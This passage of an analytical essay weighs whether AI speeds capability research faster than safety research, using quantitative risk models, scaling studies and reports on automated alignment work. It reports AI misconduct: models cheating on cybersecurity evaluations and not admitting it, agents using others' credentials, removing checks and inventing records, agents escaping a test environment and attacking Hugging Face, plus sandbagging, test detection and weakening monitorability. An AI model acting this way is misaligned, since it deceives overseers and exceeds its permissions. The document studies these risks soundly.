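| 10-fold | 1% | 67% | about 14 years |
| 100-fold | 11% | 92% | about 2½ years |
| 1,000-fold | 108% | 98% | under 4 months |

At a rate of 108 percent a year, X passes 1 within the first year. After a tenfold leap, governments would have time to debate their response. After a thousandfold leap, they would have to redirect nearly the whole economy within a few months. These figures exclude any danger from the leap itself and rest on the assumption that the hazard rate rises in proportion to technology. Nobody knows whether that is true on this scale.

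Other changes could raise demand for safety faster than wealth does. One is greater concern for the future. Aschenbrenner calculates that, at γ = 1.5, lowering the rate at which people discount the future from 2 percent a year to 1.41 percent raises that demand about as much as doubling consumption. Another is new information about the danger, because people's estimate of δ can change suddenly, while V grows slowly. If the planner in the later simulation learned that the hazard rate was already 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, β·δ·V would jump to about 4, and the best response would be to give up roughly 40 percent of consumption at once.

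## What if capability research speeds up more than safety research?

The case for speed has so far assumed that everything affecting the danger speeds up together, or that governments respond well to danger as people get richer. AI may instead speed up AI research more than much of the work on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their main result does not cover this case, and they give an example in which uneven acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

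### When technology outruns protection

In their example, the hazard rate is

δ = A · B

where A is the level of technology and B is an index of exposure, which falls as protective policies and tools improve. B follows a fixed schedule, (1+t)^(−2), whatever happens to A. Suppose A grows as (1+t)^0.5. The hazard rate is then (1+t)^(−1.5), the cumulative hazard X over all future time is 2, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is 14 percent. Now let faster research make A grow as (1+t)^1.5. The hazard rate becomes (1+t)^(−0.5), which falls too slowly for X to stay finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. (The exponents 0.5 and 1.5 are only illustrations. Any acceleration that takes the exponent from below 1 to above 1 has the same effect.)

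People on the faster path would see the hazard rate fall every year, and might reasonably think that safety research was outpacing capability research. But if A and B had both gone through the same history twice as fast, X would have dropped from 2 to 1, and the chance of survival would have risen to 37 percent.

The result is this stark partly because the acceleration is permanent. A one-time doubling of A would double X to 4 and leave a 2 percent chance of survival. The result also depends on the assumption that B does not respond to A. If governments tightened safety policy as technology advanced, the argument from wealth would apply again. Real protection probably falls between these two cases, since part of it comes from research that moves at its own pace.

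### Safety knowledge per unit of capability

To compare the two speeds, we need an equation for each kind of research. An AI company has a stock of compute, M, and gives a share x of it to capability research and a share s to safety research. The rest serves customers. In Gan's model,

dF/dt = p(F) · (x·M)^ε

dZ/dt = q(F) · y(s)

F is an index of AI capability that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. p(F) is the productivity of capability research when researchers use AI systems of capability F, and ε describes how much extra compute helps. With ε = ½, four times the compute doubles the speed of research. In the second equation, q(F) is the productivity of safety research, and y(s) rises with the share of compute that safety research receives. Z measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to Z halves the hazard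 rate.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the safety knowledge that researchers gain per unit of capability:

dZ/dF = q(F)·y(s) / ( p(F)·(x·M)^ε )

Time cancels out of the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. If AI speeds up both kinds of research by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change, and researchers know as much about safety when each new system arrives as they would have without the speedup. If AI speeds up only capability research, the ratio is divided by that factor.

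That factor could be large. In Gan's takeoff scenario, p rises tenfold, M rises eightfold and ε is ½, so capability research speeds up by a factor of 10 × √8, or about 28. The table shows three possibilities for safety research, with the shares x and s held constant. All three start from Gan's estimate of how fast safety research adds to Z, and the last column gives the level Z reaches by the end.

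| What speeds up safety research | Rise in its speed | Fall in dZ/dF | Final Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (q is constant) | none | 28-fold | 1.55 |
| Better AI (q also rises tenfold) | 10-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.3 |
| Better AI and more compute, as for capability | 28-fold | none | 7.0 |

A Z of 1.55 divides the hazard rate by about 5, and a Z of 7.0 divides it by about 1,100. The effect compounds because each addition to Z removes a fraction of the danger that remains.

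Gan's scenario assumes the first case. In it, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and under 3 months to cover the second. Safety research produces knowledge at a steady monthly rate, so five sixths of that knowledge arrives before the more dangerous half of the systems exist.

Which case is closest to the truth depends partly on how well AI can do safety work, which the next section covers. It also depends on whether safety research benefits from growing compute.

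### Does more compute make safety research faster?

In Gan's equation, the pace of safety research depends on its share of compute, s, and not on the amount. If the share stays at 5 percent, safety research progresses no faster when that 5 percent contains eight times as many chips. This would be right if larger models took proportionally more work to make safe, so that the extra work used up the extra chips.

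Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to measure this. Canale defines the alignment burden of a risk as the effort a given method needs to reduce the risk to a fixed target, and assumes that this burden grows with model size N as N^α. If safety gets a constant share of a budget that grows in proportion to N, protection stays constant when α is 1. When α is below 1, the safety budget grows faster than the burden and leaves a surplus, but when α is above 1, the same share provides less and less protection.

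Using public data on small text classifiers, Canale found that the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10 percent grew as N^0.60. A second test used open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (α = −0.05), while the compute needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew with α = 0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether α is above or below 1. The test also covered backdoors, which are hidden bad behaviours set off by a particular phrase. Safety training removed the backdoor quickly if the trainers knew the phrase, but it survived at four of the five model sizes if they didn't.

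These results suggest that Gan's assumption is too pessimistic for some risks. But they come from small models and simple two-choice tests, and the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale also proves that when the burdens of several risks add up, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the total will grow later. Suppose one risk makes up 90 percent of the burden and grows as N^0.5, while another makes up 10 percent and grows as N^1.2. The total at first grows as N^0.57. Once models are a hundred times as large, the second risk makes up most of the burden and the total's local exponent is above 1.

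Canale's exponents also describe the compute needed to apply a known method, whereas Z grows mainly when researchers find new methods. The distinction matters in cases like the backdoor result, where nobody knows what to look for and more chips help only if they help people find out. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

### When the danger falls

A steady ratio of safety knowledge to capability does not guarantee falling danger, because more capable systems may be more dangerous to begin with. Gan writes the hazard rate as

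δ = [ h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt ] · e^(−Z)

Here h(F) is the state risk of running a system of capability F, and k(F) is the transition risk of each further unit of capability, both before any protection. State risk falls as capability rises only if

dZ/dF > h′(F)/h(F)

The right-hand side is the proportional growth of unprotected hazard per unit of capability. The same condition applies to transition risk, with k in place of h.

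In Gan's scenario, the unprotected state risk grows about 1,200-fold over the takeoff period. Z would have to reach 7.1 to bring state risk back to its starting level. Among the three cases in the table, Z comes close to 7.1 only when safety research gains everything that capability research gains. In the table's first case, state risk still rises about 250-fold.

The 1,200-fold growth comes from hazard functions that Gan chose so that the model would reproduce a judgement about total risk, not from measurement. If unprotected hazard rose only fivefold, even the slowest safety research in the table would nearly cancel it by the end. So a falling dZ/dF is a warning sign, but how serious it is depends on h and k, which nobody knows.

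### Doubling one speed or both

Adding up the hazard over levels of capability, as in the earlier sections, gives

X = ∫ [ h(F)/(dF/dt) + k(F) ] · e^(−Z) dF

A faster pace shortens the time spent with each system. It can now also change Z, the knowledge available when each system arrives, and that change affects both terms.

If capability and safety research both double their pace, Z at each level of capability is unchanged. This is the sector-neutral case from earlier in Gan's scenario, in which only state risk halves and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 65 percent.

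If only capability research doubles its pace, each system arrives in half the time, with half the safety knowledge. At the end of the takeoff period, safety knowledge Z is 0.775 instead of 1.55. The lost protection multiplies the hazard, and therefore transition risk per unit of capability, by e^0.775, or 2.17. State risk per unit of capability is multiplied by only 1.09, because the dangerous system is present for half as long. Earlier in the period, when there is less knowledge to lose, state risk falls.

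The next table adds up these effects over the whole takeoff period. It is illustrative arithmetic using Gan's scenario, not a forecast.

| What doubles its pace | State risk | Transition risk | Total X | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 75% |
| Capability and safety research | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 65% |
| Capability research only | 0.68 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 87% |
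| Safety research only | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 32% |

The same doubling of capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if safety research speeds up too, but raises it by 12 if not. In this scenario, safety research has to speed up only about 1.6 times to keep total risk where it was, because the shorter exposure makes up for the rest. If all the risk were transition risk, safety research would have to double as well.

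These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan inferred its productivity from another judgement, that an early twelve-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research instead achieves nothing, and the chance at the present pace is still 75 percent, then doubling the pace of capability research alone lowers the chance to 65 percent. Uneven acceleration is harmful only because it gives up protection that safety research would have provided. People who think current safety research is useless therefore have less reason to worry about capability research outpacing it, though they may have more reason to want capability research to stop.

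The table also counts only the danger during the takeoff period. If danger continues afterwards, the company that doubled only its capability research faces it with half the knowledge.

### Changing the order of inventions

If the ratio between the two kinds of research matters this much, one response is to change the ratio instead of the overall speed. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In the earlier example, the aim would be to have the vaccine before the pathogen. This only requires influencing which of two inventions arrives sooner, not preventing one forever, which may be impossible.

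In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research funding and regulation. They favour advancing technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it, or replace it with something that provides the same benefit at less risk. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent, because governments have deliberately sped up its development to displace fossil fuels. The principle works only if people can predict which technologies will matter and can change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

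*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. This is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed, because they ask how fast society should move along a given path of technology, while differential development changes the path.

An AI company can do so most directly by moving compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes the choice of x and s as a quantitative form of differential technological development. In its starting allocation, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Half of safety learning continues without any dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from systems already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of safety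 research's share of compute. Moving 25 percentage points from capability to safety research then multiplies safety learning by 1.7 and slows capability research to 71 percent of its former pace, which together raise dZ/dF about 2.4-fold. Taking the 25 points from customers instead raises dZ/dF 1.7-fold and leaves the pace of capability research unchanged.

Either move is small next to a 28-fold fall. To hold dZ/dF at its starting value throughout takeoff, the company would have to cut capability research's share of compute from 50 percent to about half a percent by the end, even if safety research got all the rest. Moving compute helps, but on these assumptions it can't replace making safety research more productive. The same moves would achieve much more if safety learning grew in proportion to the compute devoted to it, instead of with diminishing returns as assumed here.

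### When safety research advances capability

The two equations separate capability research from safety research, but the same work often contributes to both. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call the gains in general capability from safety research "capabilities externalities". For example, making models more truthful is a safety goal, but one way to do it is to make them more accurate, which capability researchers also want. Training models to satisfy their users also improves general capability, because users prefer smarter models.

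In the studies that Canale reviews, that second kind of training, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers, weakened some other abilities in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. This gives companies a commercial reason to do such safety training on larger models, and it also makes those models more capable.

Such spillovers weaken differential development, but in this model they reduce the benefit of real safety research without reversing it. In the extreme case, every chip devoted to safety research also advances capability as much as a chip in capability research does. Moving 25 points of compute from capability to safety research then no longer slows capability, and dZ/dF rises 1.7-fold instead of 2.4-fold. If the compute comes from customers, capability speeds up by a fifth, and dZ/dF still rises 1.4-fold. But if the 25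 points move from customers to work that people label safety research but that adds nothing to Z, dZ/dF falls by 17 percent, because capability still speeds up.

To tell these cases apart, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers report a method's effect on general capability alongside its effect on safety. A method counts as differential progress if it improves the balance between the two. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers are generally better at detecting anomalies, but researchers have found ways to improve detection without raising accuracy.

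They also discuss the objection that researchers need more capable systems to study the dangers of capable systems. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities everyone else is already producing. This reply fits the equations well, because if q rises with F, safety research benefits from better AI no matter who built it. The objection would be stronger if capability research were about to stall, but there is no sign of that.

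### How much safety comes with capability anyway

Spillovers from capability research to safety could make the problem easier. More capable systems make fewer careless mistakes, and a system that predicts the results of its actions more accurately may do less unintended harm. If these effects were large enough, h(F) would fall without any dedicated safety research.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether the more capable models of the time also did better on safety tests. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, they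 note that the mathematics scores of two American university entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5 percent.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
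| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and warned that tests like the first three make safetywashing easy. A high score on such a test can still reflect a real reduction in danger, but it isn't evidence that safety research caused the reduction. Correlations across models can also mislead, because a company with a large budget may spend more on both capability and safety. Spending can't be the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, though, since the correlation was still 69.7 percent among models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants.

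The pattern in the table suggests that greater capability improves a model's knowledge of what is right more reliably than it improves its behaviour. Ren and colleagues also suggest this distinction but advise against relying on it without measurements. The choice of formula can also determine the result. Using two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, they found correlations with capability of 20.1 percent and 95.5 percent.

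Later work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also finds no dependable link between capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1). But they did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (0.08). When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the two safety correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, but the margins of error are too wide for either change to be statistically clear.

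*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports that, across 18 open models that planned physical tasks, the rate of safe plans rose with model size only 0.45 times as fast as the rate of workable plans (95 percent confidence interval, 0.34 to 0.55). Most of the increase in safe plans came from better planning. A separate measure of whether the models were trying to avoid danger stayed between 38 and 57 percent across model sizes.

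Safety thus seems to improve somewhat with capability, but not enough to keep pace, and some kinds of behaviour may not improve at all. Developers' deliberate efforts appear to matter more. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. In the blackmail and leak scenarios, Mistral-Large behaved badly in 85 percent of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 percent. Wang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the companies' methods caused the difference, since each company contributed only a few models. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent research, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents substantially less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have predicted.

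## Is safety research as easy to automate as capability research?

If greater capability brings only part of the safety that more dangerous systems need, deliberate research has to supply the rest. In Gan's equations, q(F) is the productivity of safety research and p(F) is the productivity of capability research. The question is whether q rises along with p as AI improves. Gan's scenario keeps q constant, which is probably too pessimistic because safety researchers use AI too, but q could still rise much less than p.

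### The same tools for both

Most of the debate is about alignment research, the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend. Much of its daily work resembles other AI research. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment*, a forum post, points out that alignment researchers also write and debug complicated code, use compute and look for good training data. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that they can use the same AI tools as everyone else. He expects later systems to automate the whole process, from proposing and criticising ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results, and considers this the most important use of AI for safety.

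OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes the same argument among the company's reasons for automating research, stating that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. By its own measurements, OpenAI already has a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If such a system were equally good at safety and capability research, a company could set dZ/dF, the safety knowledge gained per unit of capability, by deciding how many copies work on each.

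Safety research might gain more from automation than capability research does. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has many more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Where progress is limited by a shortage of people, automated researchers should help a lot, provided that the neglected projects don't also need large amounts of compute.

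Google DeepMind's 2025 safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argues that if automated research set off a feedback loop, people would have very little time to notice and respond to new problems, so AI would have to speed up the work of reducing risk as well. This is a good reason to try to automate safety research, but not evidence that it will work.

### Who checks the results?

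Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that the main obstacle is evaluation, which means telling good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate. For example, no experiment on today's models can settle whether a system that behaves well while people can switch it off would still behave well once they couldn't.

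Carlsmith therefore proposes that AI systems first do a huge amount of the checkable research, including research on how to supervise and inspect AI systems. People would then use the results to automate the conceptual research safely. The plan depends on the checkable research helping with the conceptual research, and on having enough time between the two.

Capability research has a more reliable test of success than safety research. A LessWrong forum commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that revenue, and later chip and electricity production, will show whether capability research is working, while only fallible human judgement can show whether alignment research is. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, which may be impossible after the worst alignment failures. The commenter concludes that capability research may be easier to automate,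 however hard people work on automating alignment. That is possible, but the contrast is less sharp in daily work, where many safety projects have a clear score and many capability projects do not.

A made-up example shows how much checking could matter. Suppose a capability project and a safety project each take ten weeks, five to produce a result and five to check it. AI then makes producing both results ten times as fast. If automatic tests also make checking the capability result ten times as fast, that project takes one week. If people still have to check the safety result at their old pace, that project takes five and a half weeks. Capability research is now 10 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast, so dZ/dF falls 5.5-fold, even though AI sped up the production of both results equally.

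A company in this position could save time by checking less. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated alignment research could then produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, leading people to deploy a misaligned system by mistake. This could happen even if no AI system is scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets errors through.

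Even small error rates can make a safety assessment unreliable. If an assessment rests on 20 independent conclusions, each 98 percent likely to be right, there is only a 67 percent chance that all of them are right. Having more agents review the work helps less if they are copies of the same model, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

Scheming would make the problem worse. A scheming system could sabotage alignment research or deliberately do it badly (sandbagging). It could do the same to capability research, but there the sabotage would tend to show up as a weaker model.

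There is better evidence that models cheat, which is a milder kind of untrustworthiness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). When asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, but it warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on how developers train a model, so developers can presumably reduce it.

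### What OpenAI's agents do on their own

The best public data on agents in a working AI company come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

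Success varies widely by type of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the same report that appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
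| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Safety researchers need most of these tasks done as much as capability researchers do. The low figure for building environments may be a particular problem for safety researchers, since a test for misbehaviour is of little use unless the environment is realistic. But capability researchers also need environments, to train models by trial and error, so the table doesn't clearly show that either kind of research is easier to automate.

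The success rates don't closely follow how easy the work is to check, either. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates across broad categories of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Agents do best at communication, which has no obvious automatic score, and worst at infrastructure, where engineers can test code for running models by running it. Differences in difficulty could easily explain this, since a summary for colleagues is usually easier to write than fast, reliable code for thousands of chips.

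OpenAI's measure of success may also hide the effect of checkability. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the results of safety research are uncertain more often than those of capability research, the measure leaves out the work where agents might have the most trouble. Agents also still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

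OpenAI's interviews suggest that AI contributes more ideas in some research areas than in others. Staff who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights. According to Infobae, staff working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. Pretraining has an unusually clear measure of success, how well a model predicts text, which may make it easier for an agent to find a useful change. However, post-training also makes models more capable, so the interviews don't separate safety research from capability research, and they cover only a handful of ideas.

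Documented workweeks in safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and to existing researchers changing their focus. The growth sped up after July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

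This figure measures human effort, not how much AI speeds up safety work. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, with λ at 0.6, 77 percent more effort makes safety research about 1.4 times as fast. In Gan's scenario, it would have to be 1.6 times as fast to offset a doubling in the pace of capability research. With no duplication, the extra effort would be just enough. Moving staff to safety research can help offset a twofold acceleration like the one METR measured at Anthropic, but not for long, because a company runs out of people to move.

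In the September report, OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### Agents as alignment researchers

The most striking success so far is an Anthropic experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for a future problem in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) gives the setup. The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. Researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

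PGR = (student's score with weak teacher − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and the student would get 80 percent right if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. In the example just given, the student would get 64.6 percent right at the humans' PGR and 79.4 percent right at the agents'. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

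This is strong evidence that agents can do at least some alignment research, and Wen and colleagues conclude that automating such research is already practical. But we can't tell from it how much faster agents are than people, because the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working ten hours a day for a week would have worked 140. The people might have done much better with as much time, though that would have cost far more.

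The experiment also had an automatic score, which the real problem lacks. Anthropic could calculate the PGR because it had the correct answers, which it hid from the student. When an AI system is more capable than any person, nobody may have the correct answers. A high score on a chat dataset with two small models could also depend on features of those models or that dataset. The methods are much more valuable if they also work on other tasks and on models near the frontier.

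Agents have done far worse without a score to follow. In the test on two unpublished papers, the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results. The agents mostly made mistakes of judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When they reviewed their own work, they found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but they responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

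These two experiments fit the idea that AI gains most where success is easy to measure. The paper on the unpublished-papers test also takes this view, citing rapid progress in making AI systems more efficient. But an automatic score isn't enough, since Epoch AI's agents also had a measurable target and still fell far short of the human training method they were trying to match. The weak-to-strong agents may have had an easier problem, or one where many small experiments add up. With so few experiments, on different tasks and with different models, it is hard to tell how much the results depend on how easily success can be checked and how much on the difficulty of the problem.

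AI also does safety work that falls between these extremes. OpenAI uses auditor agents that change tasks and environments to look for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that the agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. People can verify each flaw the agents find without having known in advance what to look for, so searching for flaws is easier to automate than showing that none remain.

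### Tests that go out of date

The search for flaws also needs tests that work on the next model. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers depend on this oversight because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that, in models AISI tested before their release, many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

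OpenAI notes that more capable models are also better at spotting artificial tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that models notice tests more often than researchers realise, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Models can also behave better outside tests. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

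Large numbers of agents may add little to safety testing if the model being tested can tell the trials from real work. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tasks without a failure. Agents make that many trials practical, but three million trials that the model recognizes may reveal little more than a thousand would. Researchers would then need a more realistic test, and agents are still bad at building test environments.

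It also means that safety knowledge can become obsolete. OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. In Gan's model, however, Z never falls. Suppose instead that each new generation makes a third of existing safety knowledge obsolete, and that researchers add 1 to Z between generations. Z then levels off at 3, which divides the hazard rate by 20. If generations arrive twice as fast and safety research keeps its old pace, researchers add only 0.5 each time, so Z levels off at 1.5, which divides the hazard rate by only 4.5. Capability research doesn't have this problem on the same scale, because a more efficient training method usually still works on the next model.

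*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress in general. If he is right, safety research would be a bottleneck within capability research, and capability could not get far ahead of safety. But a company can train a model it cannot monitor, so this bottleneck exists only if companies or governments enforce it.

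Pachocki also considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It need not be circular, since smarter models could make safety research productive enough that each step in capability brings more protection than danger. The argument depends on how fast q rises with F, and the evidence that models are getting harder to evaluate counts against a fast rise.

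### Measuring the two speed-ups

Nobody knows yet how much AI speeds up safety research, or how that compares with the speedup for capability research. A staff survey would be an easy way to get a crude first comparison. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Someone indifferent between losing the agents and losing 40 percent of the team values the agents about as much as having two thirds more colleagues. Comparing the answers of safety and capability staff would show whether one group thinks it gains more, although people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

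Controlled trials would give a better comparison. Researchers of similar experience would work with and without agents, with the same compute and deadline. Some would try to make a small model more capable, and others would look for flaws planted in a model. The trials would have to count the hours people spend checking the agents' work and subtract results that later turn out to be wrong. The tasks would have to be a fair sample of each field, including conceptual work, because researchers are likely to delegate the tasks that agents do well. Researchers would also have to repeat the safety trials on newer models to see whether the methods still work.

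Even then, the two results would be in different units. Capability has an accepted, if imperfect, scale in the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar. The equivalent for safety would be the fall in the hazard rate, which nobody can observe. Success at finding hidden flaws is a reasonable substitute, but it covers only the kinds of flaw that people already know how to plant. The failures that matter most may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist today, so a trial of this kind would probably make safety research look easier to automate than it is.

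## In cybersecurity and biology, do attackers or defenders gain more from faster research?

Attacks on computer systems happen every day, so cybersecurity has a long record of how often protection fails, which AI safety lacks. Few of these attacks come close to a catastrophe, but they show who benefits when both sides get better tools. A program that finds software flaws helps whichever side runs it.

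### A finite supply of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts in the same proportion. One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system contains N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, while defenders independently find a share d and fix them. On average, attackers then hold

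zero-days = N · a · (1 − d)

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders put equal effort into finding them. If each side finds 10, defenders have probably found only one of the attackers' 10, so attackers have 9 zero-days (flaws that defenders don't know about). If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. If each finds 90, attackers have 9 again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In this example, doubling both sides' effort helps attackers if each side was finding less than a third of the flaws, and helps defenders if each was finding more.

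Defenders win in the long run because the software flaws run out. In missile defence, by contrast, every interceptor has some chance of missing, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path to it.

Real software differs from the simple model in several ways. Developers keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also points out that the model's favourable result for defenders assumes companies will invest in security. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours defenders.

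The model also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. Three discoveries from 2026 show how important that assumption is.

### A flaw that nobody had to fix

HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard, and experts had been reviewing it for two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in the field, found a much better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

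For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. They withdrew HAWK the next day, and protection took no time because nobody was using the scheme.

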